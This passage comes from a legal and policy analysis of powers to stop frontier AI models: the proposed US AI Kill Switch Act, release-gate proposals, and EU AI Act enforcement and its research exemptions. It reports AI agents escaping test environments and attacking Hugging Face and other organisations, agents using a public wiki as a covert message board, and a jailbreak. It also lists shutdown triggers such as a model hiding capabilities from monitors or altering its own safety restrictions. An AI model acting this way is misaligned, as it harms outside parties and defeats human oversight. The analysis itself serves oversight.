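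The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would create the order-making power that SB 1047 lacked. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems developed using more than $100 million of computing power at market prices, but only if the company also offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year.

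Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. The secretary, acting through the director of CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, could order any of these steps after deciding that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
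- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

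Only the second of these requires any harm. Read literally, the fourth could apply to a coding agent that deletes a file to make a test pass. The bill requires the secretary's order to be proportionate to the incident, so a small lapse should not lead to a full shutdown.

The triggers also exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when they attacked Hugging Face. The government would reply that a test ends once the model has broken into someone else's computers, and the bill does define red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But it does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, which may explain the wording. The Fable 5 jailbreak would probably not have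 qualified either, because a person had got round the safeguards and nobody had shown serious harm.

The bill's list of possible orders does not mention training. The list is not exhaustive, so the secretary might argue that halting further training was a proportionate response to an incident. Because the secretary could act only after an incident, that argument would be strongest for a new version of a model already on sale and weak for a new model that had not yet caused one. For the same reason, the bill would not let the secretary block a release because of alarming test results.

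A company would have to obey an order while contesting it. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and a request unanswered after five days would count as denied. It would also have 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day after a hearing, and the attorney general could seek a court order. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, and the secretary would have to verify compliance and report to Congress. The bill does not specify when an order expires or what a company must show to switch its model back on, so a mistaken order could last until the secretary or a court lifted it.

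The legislative tracker PolicyRisk listed the AI Kill Switch Act as in committee in August. No later action is publicly known, so the bill's supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### The argument over a release gate

Some developers want the government to have more power than the Kill Switch Act would give it. Shortly before the June export order, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an essay on AI policy that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein points out that Amodei also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". After losing Fable 5, Anthropic complained about how the government had acted but still accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process.

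In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, an article in War on the Rocks, Rasser (2026) proposes an independent agency, built around CAISI, that would review each frontier model for 30 days before release and publish written findings. If a credible and acute threat appeared later, the agency would have 72 hours to examine it and could then issue a temporary order. It would need independent validation and a written decision within 30 days to keep the order in place. Missing a deadline would end the restriction, and the developer could go to court.

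The agency would also have options between approving a model and switching it off. It could respond to a narrow jailbreak with a patch and monitoring, and to a moderate risk of misuse with narrower access and better logging. Rasser would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security. Under his scheme, officials who worried about Fable 5 in June could have required a fix while most customers kept using the model.

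Rasser argues that the agency could assess a frontier model in 72 hours, even though developers spend months testing one, because it would be checking one specific claim against results from its earlier review. This is plausible for a jailbreak that testers can repeat, but less so for a model that has begun to behave strangely for reasons its developer does not understand. The agency would also need far more people. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, while one estimate is that it needs $84 million a year.

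A compulsory review might also slow American companies and send their customers to cheaper Chinese models. Rasser thinks the delay would be small because developers already test their models before release, and the agency could work alongside them. He adds that companies can plan for a scheduled review but not for a sudden shutdown like the one in June. His argument is persuasive if the agency keeps to its 30 days, but less so if developers have to wait in a queue. That is a real danger for a small agency when several companies release models in the same month.

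The most serious objection is that whoever has the power to block releases will use it politically. An administration could hold back a critic's model or approve a dangerous one from an ally. The retaliation that Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case makes this plausible. Hegseth also publicly celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon. Such officials would have more influence over AI companies if every new model needed their approval, and a refusal under a clear statute would be harder to overturn than the June order.

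Rasser replies that politics and private influence already decide these cases. The June order began when Amazon, which he describes as a competitor of Anthropic, took its findings privately to a cabinet secretary. His remedies include staggered fixed terms for the agency's leaders, several competing outside evaluators, funding from Congress instead of industry fees, and an expiry date that would force Congress to review the agency.

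He goes too far in claiming that a statutory agency would carry strictly less risk of capture than the present system. The June order affected two models for 18 days, whereas requiring approval before release would give officials a say over every frontier model. Fixed terms may not protect the agency's leaders from being fired by the president. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not limit the president's power to dismiss the single director of a powerful regulator.

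Written findings and automatic deadlines are more promising safeguards, because they work even if the agency's leaders are loyal to the president. A developer could use written findings to show a judge that the evidence did not support the decision, which Anthropic could hardly have done with a letter that gave no details. With an automatic deadline, the restriction would end if the agency did nothing. These safeguards offer less protection against favouritism, since a developer that gets approval for a dangerous model has no reason to sue. Congress would have to let someone else challenge an approval, and Rasser does not say who that should be.

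The same gate would also come too late to prevent most training or early internal use, because Amodei's proposal concerns deployment and the reported Senate power concerns release. Of these American proposals, only SB 1047 expressly required a developer to be able to stop a training run.

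## The European Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

Article 93 of the AI Act already lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, seek the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose AI model. This power is close to the one that Congress has been debating. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products, so the category includes every frontier model. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the companies that provide these models.

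The Commission has had this power only since 2 August 2026. Companies that place models on the EU market, which the Act calls providers, have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. This grace period covers models such as OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, but none of the frontier models of 2026.

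### From the compute threshold to an evaluation

The Act's heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Companies plan the size of a training run in advance, so the notice may be due before the run ends, but the provider can continue without waiting for a reply. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission may reject that argument, and it may also designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative.

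The Commission may also learn of a danger from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts with two-year terms. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported their appointment in early June. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert must give facts and reasons. The Commission does not have to investigate an alert, but it may use its powers to do so after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states.

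Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information, such as the provider's reports on its own safety tests. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert. It must consult the AI Board first, and the Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

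*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules adopted in July, specifies that the Commission may request access to the model's weights and the servers that host it, the ability to inspect and change its internal state, and any access that the provider's own employees have. That probably includes versions without safeguards, if staff use them. This is more than CAISI can require under its voluntary agreements.

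The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the evaluation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, supported this in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) because a provider that watched the tests could adapt its model to them. The trade association CCIA Europe (2026) objected that logs are a security measure and that the Act requires strong cybersecurity for such models. A company would most want a record when outsiders have access to its weights. The final rules allow the Commission to have logs disabled only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, which partly meets the objection.

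### What Article 93 requires

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes information requests, evaluations and measures as escalating steps. The Commission will probably use them in that order, but the Act does not always require that order.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may make three kinds of request to a provider "where necessary and appropriate". It may ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. It may ask for measures to mitigate a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk at EU level. It may also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

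Under Article 93, only a request for mitigation depends on an evaluation and a serious concern. On a literal reading, the Commission needs more evidence to request a new safeguard than to request the model's withdrawal from the market. A withdrawal request would not require a breach of the Act, or even a model with systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that it may already request the withdrawal of an older model whose provider has until 2027 to comply.

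Christoph reads the article more narrowly, as allowing the AI Office to request any of the three measures only once it identifies non-compliance or a serious systemic risk. That would be a more sensible rule, but his reading adds a condition that the legislators attached to one measure and left out of another.

The practical difference between these readings may be small because EU law requires public authorities to act proportionately. An authority may not impose a severe measure if a milder one would achieve the same aim, and the words "necessary and appropriate" suggest the same limit. To defend a withdrawal in court, the Commission would have to explain why better safeguards would not have been enough. An evaluation would usually supply the best evidence for this, but the Commission could more safely skip one if the provider's own incident report already showed that the safeguards had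 failed.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models, so lawyers must reason by analogy. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also means returning or disabling what customers already have. For a model that runs on the provider's servers, both would mean cutting off customers in the EU. Companies can do this by location, which is far easier than sorting users by nationality, as the June order required Anthropic to do. The model would remain available elsewhere, so a withdrawal would do little to protect European networks from an attacker who used it in another country.

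Recall works badly for open-weight models, since it does not delete downloaded copies. CCIA Europe raised this problem in its response to the draft rules and also warned that removing a model could disrupt many products other companies had built on it. A restriction might be less disruptive. For example, the Commission could ask a provider to limit a model to vetted organisations, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 at the White House's request.

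Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their conduct. Anthropic made a similar bargain with the Commerce Department in June, but no statute set out a procedure. Under the July rules, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks its commitments or the systemic risks change significantly.

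Article 93 does not set out how a provider gets a withdrawn model back on the market. Binding commitments could include the conditions for its return. Without them, the provider would have to persuade the Commission that its withdrawal request was no longer necessary, or go to court.

### Paying the fine and carrying on

The Act penalises providers for refusing a request under Article 93. If a provider intentionally or negligently fails to comply, Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some other requests in EU law are voluntary. For instance, a company does not have to answer when the AI Office makes a "simple request" for information about certain AI systems.

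The same ceiling applies to a provider that breaches the Act, withholds information or denies access to a model. Article 101 sets no lower ceiling for the last two, although Christoph gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. He estimates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Even so, the fine alone might not be enough to make a provider withdraw a model. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, a fifth of it earned in the EU, would face a maximum fine of €600 million. If it withdrew its only model from the EU, it would lose that much revenue in about eight weeks. This comparison leaves out the harm to its reputation and the customers who would not want to build on a model that the Commission considered too dangerous to sell.

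The Commission could probably fine the company again if it continued to refuse, since the July rules refer to "continuing or repeated conduct" when they set the time limit for fines. Each new fine would require new preliminary findings and another chance for the company to respond. Daily penalties would put steadier pressure on the company. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", but as Uuk points out, neither it nor the draft procedural rules specify when the Commission could impose them, the procedure or the maximum amount. The final rules don't specify these either. A court would be unlikely to uphold a daily penalty without a clearer legal basis.

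Article 93 does not let the Commission shut down a model itself or order a cloud company to stop running it. A provider that chose to pay fines instead of complying could keep its model online unless another authority or a court intervened.

### Stronger powers over systems

The Commission has stronger powers over some products built on a model than over the model itself. The Act distinguishes a model from an "AI system", such as a chatbot with its own interface. OpenAI can face both sets of powers because it provides the GPT models as well as ChatGPT, which is an AI system.

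The Act's original text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, already gave the AI Office the powers of a market-surveillance authority (a product-safety regulator) over AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, made the AI Office the only supervisor of most such systems. It also extended this role to systems whose model was made by another company in the same group, and to systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise systems in some sensitive fields, including those for critical infrastructure and those that courts, police and banks provide or use in certain ways. The Omnibus entered into force three days after its publication on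 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

For these systems, the AI Office can issue orders as well as requests. It can prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall a system after notifying the national authority for the market concerned, as the European Commission's *Article 75* sets out. It can also inspect a company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. For the company in the example above, the maximum penalty would be about €2.7 million a day. After about seven months, the total would exceed the maximum one-off fine for defying a request about a model.

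The Omnibus also gives the AI Office the powers in Article 14(4) of the EU's 2019 market-surveillance regulation. That article allows an authority to require internet companies to restrict access to a website if nothing else will remove a serious risk. This may be the only way for the AI Office to cut off a chatbot whose provider ignores it. Restricting the website would not affect customers who build their own products on the model through a programming interface.

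At the end of 2026, however, the AI Office has few grounds to use these powers against a frontier chatbot. The powers mostly depend on a breach of the Act's rules for systems, and the Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The remaining rules include bans on certain practices and duties to label AI-made content. A chatbot that helped its users break into power stations might violate none of them. The Commission would then have to act against the underlying model, for which the penalties are weaker.

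### Interim measures and court review

The July rules, which entered into force on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, gave the Commission a faster option. In urgent cases, Article 5(3) allows the Commission to order interim measures against a model provider, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that appears to show an infringement before a full investigation (a prima facie finding).

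CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete this article from the draft. It argued that the AI Act grants interim powers only over systems, and that the Commission cannot give itself new powers in rules meant to implement the Act. The objection is serious because the Act authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, and the power to keep a product off the market is more than a detail of either.

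The Commission could plausibly argue that Article 93 implies a power to act quickly. In *Camera Care* (1980), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, even though the relevant regulation did not mention them, because its final decisions might otherwise come too late to matter. The analogy is imperfect because the competition regulation let the Commission require a company to end an infringement, whereas Article 93 refers to requests. It is unclear whether the Court would accept the argument.

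CCIA Europe also complained that providers would have no right to be heard before an interim order. This complaint is weaker because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* shows, the Act already gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the 2019 regulation. Those rights normally include at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. But in an urgent case an authority can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards, so the provider of a dangerous model could lose access to the European market before it is heard.

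Uuk supported interim measures but wanted them to apply more broadly. The Commission can order them only before it opens formal proceedings. Uuk called this limit arbitrary because a serious danger might emerge during a long investigation. The Commission could still make an ordinary Article 93 request at that stage. Uuk also asked the Commission to confirm that interim measures apply to models already on sale. The final text does not expressly confirm this, but the Act defines "making available" as supplying a model for distribution or use, and a company that runs a model for European customers is still supplying it.

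A bigger weakness is that Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine. The Commission could fine the provider for the underlying infringement after proving it, or it could frame the order as an Article 93 request. Either course would give the provider another argument in court.

The Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. A company would normally start in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and could appeal. Judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They can annul a withdrawal decision but not rewrite it, and they tend to give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions.

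Challenging the measure in court does not suspend it. The provider would have to ask the court's president to suspend it and show, among other things, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Lost sales rarely qualify unless they threaten the company's survival, because the company might recover the money later. A large developer with customers outside Europe would therefore struggle to keep its model on the market during the case. It would still have a fuller right of review than Anthropic had against the June export order.

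### Measure 4.2 of the Code of Practice

Providers may also have committed to holding back models themselves by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that companies can use to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to set criteria for how much systemic risk they will accept and to assess each model against them. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory commits to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must reduce the risks and reassess the model before proceeding. In the meantime it must, as necessary, keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it.

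Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes Measure 4.2, and Meta has not signed the Code.

Measure 4.2 goes further than Article 93 in that it expressly covers development and use as well as sale, though the Act's research exemption may make this added coverage hard to enforce. The larger difficulty is that each company writes its own criteria and applies them to its own model. A company that sets a lenient limit, or honestly underestimates a danger, can release the model without breaking its promise.

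The Commission cannot fine a company just for breaking the Code. The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", and they do not create a legal presumption that a signatory complies with the Act. But Article 55 separately requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a company that released a model after judging its risks unacceptable would find it hard to claim that it had mitigated them. Its own assessment would be strong evidence in support of a fine, and might establish the prima facie infringement needed for an interim order. California's SB 53 works similarly, with a much smaller maximum penalty.

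A provider that has not signed the Code has made no such promise, but it still has the duties in Article 55. Christoph notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories will receive more trust and other providers can expect more requests for information.

### Speed and staff

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with companies the AI Office's "first tool of choice". It adds that the Office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient. Dialogue is a reasonable way to fix an incomplete safety report, but it is less suited to an urgent danger because a company that wants more time can prolong the talks.

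If the dialogues fail, a fine will take months at least. The Commission has to gather evidence, perhaps evaluate the model, and send preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, up from 14 in the draft. CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, and a limited number of its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the Commission's file without redactions. These protections are valuable, but they mean the threat of a fine will not stop a model quickly.

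A withdrawal request could be faster because it doesn't require an evaluation or a prior fine. It would take at least two weeks with the normal hearing, though an interim order could in principle take a day or two. The AI Office would first need to know enough to justify the decision, because the Commission has to state its reasons and a court can annul a decision that lacks them. A letter with as little explanation as the one Anthropic received in June would not be enough.

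It also has few staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36 in late July. A Commission official told Soares that the whole AI Office had 145 people, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

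The current team is about the size of CAISI, but CAISI does not also have to build legal cases against companies with thousands of engineers and lawyers. The Omnibus gave the AI Office many more systems to supervise and requires the EU to give it "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and its small staff leaves it little alternative.

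The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives some idea of what to expect. It opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect, and then against TikTok, Meta and others. Christoph recounts that none of the early cases produced a fine in the first year, but he thinks they still made companies take the law more seriously.

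The Commission would also have to consider the US government's reaction. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most frontier developers are American, so an order to withdraw one of their models could start a trade dispute. The Commission might accept that risk after a serious attack in Europe, but it would find the decision much harder if the only evidence were an alarming test result.

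### The EU's emergency laws

Two EU laws written for crises are of little use as a quicker way to act against a model. Article 36 of the Digital Services Act applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require very large platforms and search engines to assess how their services contribute to the threat and to take measures against it, initially for up to three months.

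This mechanism could affect a model inside a service that the Commission has designated as very large, such as Google Search. If people were using the search engine's AI features to plan attacks, Google would have to respond, and it might switch those features off. But the company chooses the measures, so the Commission could not require Google to do this. The mechanism would not cover the same model when Google sold direct access to software developers.

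The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act of 2024 is meant to keep goods, services and workers moving within the EU during a crisis, after governments closed borders and hoarded medical supplies at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Once the member states' governments have activated the law's emergency mode, the Commission can ask companies for information about their supplies and ask them to prioritise orders for scarce goods. The law does not let the Commission ban a product or close a service. The priority requests resemble orders under the US Defense Production Act, but a company can decline one if it gives good reasons, so the Commission could not use them to take over a data centre in the middle of a training run.

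## Whether EU law reaches training and internal use: the first investigations

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models mostly depend on a model being on the European market, but its first enforcement case concerns models that were being tested. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. The Commission can penalise the companies for this only if the AI Act covers at least some of what a developer does with a model before selling it, and a power over training runs would need the same legal basis.

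### The requests for information

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. More than 30 companies received one. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include reporting serious incidents and protecting their models from attack. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but the Commission can fine a company for ignoring one or answering falsely.

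Some of the questions concern problems similar to what went wrong in July. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the requests covered security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* adds that the Commission asked how companies would prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked what access companies give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

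It is unclear when OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests. In September the Commission indicated that the August requests had gone mainly to companies that were not already in informal talks with the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic were both in such talks. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had confirmed by 12 October that both companies, as well as several Chinese companies, had received requests. On 14 October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

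The Commission had mentioned its strongest power a month earlier, on 11 September, when a journalist asked its spokesman Thomas Regnier about OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was describing Article 93 in general and did not threaten to use it against a particular model. A recall would also be a strange remedy for a failed test of an unreleased model, because customers would not have the model yet.

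On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In early December, neither company was publicly known to face formal proceedings or an order. Opening proceedings would be a step towards a fine, but it would also rule out interim measures in the same case, because the July rules allow them only before proceedings open.

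The companies also have an objection based on timing. Both incidents happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers, and EU law does not allow a penalty that did not exist at the time of the conduct. The Commission would probably answer that a provider with an inadequate risk assessment keeps breaking the Act until it corrects the assessment.

### The exclusions for research and testing

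The companies' main defence is Article 2(8), which excludes from the Act "research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Recital 97 supports this defence by providing that duties for general-purpose models start once a provider places them on the market. Recitals, the introductory paragraphs of a law, help courts interpret its articles but cannot override them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers said in October that the research exemption put testing out of the Commission's reach.

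They are probably right about a new model in a closed test. The defence is weaker if the company was testing a model it already sold in Europe, because Article 2(8) covers only what happens before a model reaches the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life starts with its first large training run, and later versions that the same provider develops from that run count as the same model. A developer testing an upgrade to a model on sale might therefore be unable to use the exclusion. However, the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the developer could reply that it releases and assesses each version separately.

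Article 2(8) also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic did not set out to run such a trial, even though an agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world. The exception would be a better argument against a company that deliberately gave an unfinished agent access to live websites.

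Article 2(6) is less of an obstacle for the Commission. It excludes models and systems that a company designs and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The most detailed analysis of this wording is *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary on whether the Act covers models that only their developers use. It points out that recital 25 distinguishes scientific from "product-oriented" research, and uses the EU's chemicals regulation to look for the boundary between them. That regulation treats work as scientific research if it is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and puts research to develop a product or improve its manufacture in a separate category.

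By analogy, Pistillo would exempt a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem, but not a system that improves the company's training methods. He acknowledges that the comparison is loose, since the Large Hadron Collider is both scientific and enormous. EU data-protection law also treats scientific research broadly, including privately funded work. Even so, the word "sole" excludes most frontier models, because their developers also use them for programming and to build the next product. A company might have a better claim to the exemption for a model that it trained and used only to prove theorems.

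### When internal use might count

Developers often use a model internally for some time before they release it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and he cites an estimate from the evaluation group METR that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. He argues that the AI Act can apply during this period, although he accepts that the question is open.

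His best argument about internal use rests on the difference between a model and a system. The Act covers a provider that puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying the system "for own use in the Union". A developer rarely has its staff use a bare model; it connects the model to tools, company code and computing power, and the result is a system. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. The duties for general-purpose models would then apply even if the company had no customers for the model.

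The same recital contains a serious counter-argument, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The duties should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission can hardly rely on one sentence of the recital and ignore another, so it would have to argue that the internal use was essential to a product, which is plausible if the model writes most of the code for a commercial successor. It could also argue that an agent affected people's rights by getting into their personal data. A company whose staff use the model mainly to draft memos would have a good defence.

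Pistillo's argument helps less with the July incidents. Under the Act, a provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its intended purpose, and a company still testing what a system might do has not normally done so. Pistillo himself reads Article 2(8) as excluding work done before internal use, as well as work done before public release. On his reading, the Act could apply when a developer gives an agent to its engineers in Dublin, but it might not apply to the same agent's escape from a test a week earlier.

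Pistillo also considers whether internal use could directly amount to placing a model on the market. A court would probably reject this reading unless the internal use was closely tied to something the company sold. The Act defines placing on the market as first supplying the model, whether paid or free, for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity". The EU's deforestation regulation uses a similar phrase to include goods that a trader uses in its own business, and the Commission's AI guidelines mention internal processes in their examples of market placement. But few people would describe a model that only its developer's staff can use as being on the market. As Pistillo concedes, this reading would also remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

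A narrower argument based on Article 55 seems more promising for the Commission. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The risk assessments in the Code of Practice also cover a model's whole life, including development. Even if the duty in Article 55 starts only when the company sells the model, the company must by then have dealt with risks from the development stage. The Commission could argue that the company sold a model without properly assessing dangers that the test had exposed, and it would not need to show that the test itself was unlawful.

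The Commission appears to be thinking along similar lines. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument depends on a link between the model in the incident and one on sale in Europe, and it does not apply to a model that the company never sells there. Pistillo notes that the duty to look back at how a company developed a model covered by the Act is separate from the question of whether the Act covers internal use at all.

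OpenAI gave the Commission a little support when it filed an incident report in another case, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Filing the report suggests that OpenAI thought this duty might apply, although a cautious company would probably file one even if it disagreed. Cornelißen notes that Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The timing matters because OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the episode weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September.

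Pistillo also argues on policy grounds that if the Act covered internal systems in general but excluded those built on general-purpose models, it would regulate weaker systems but not the most capable ones. That would be a strange result, but legislators may have accepted it to protect research, and a court cannot remove an exclusion just because it leads to bad policy.

### What notification gives the Commission

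The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can apply before training ends, which is hard to reconcile with a complete exclusion for development. Recital 112 describes early notice as a way for the AI Office to anticipate a model's arrival on the market and start talking to the provider.

The most natural way to reconcile the two rules is to read the notification duty as applying only to companies that intend to place the model on the EU market. The Act defines a provider of a general-purpose model as someone who develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market. A company with no plans to do so could argue that it is not yet a provider and has nothing to notify. The Commission would find it hard to disprove the lack of such plans during the run, unless the company had already announced a European launch.

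Once the Commission receives the notice, it knows that the model exists and roughly how large it is. It can suggest a meeting, prepare an evaluation and ask what safeguards the company is planning. But the notice is not an application for approval, and it does not make the other duties in Article 55 apply any earlier. If the Commission demanded access to the unfinished weights, the company could object that there was no compliance to assess yet. A request to withdraw the model under Article 93 would have no effect, because the model would not be on the market yet.

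The AI Office has other ways to learn about training. It has launched a whistleblower tool, Mätzler notes, and employees may know more about a dangerous run than the company puts in its notice. Signatories of the Code must also submit reports on the models they sell. These reports describe how a company has used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months. The Commission could learn from them about internal research that the company would not otherwise have to disclose, but they don't give it the power to stop that research.

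### A model trained in Texas

Suppose an American company already sells a model in Europe and has signed the Code of Practice. It starts training a new model from scratch in Texas, with compute well above the threshold, and plans to use it only for its own research. The new model is far better at hacking than the old one.

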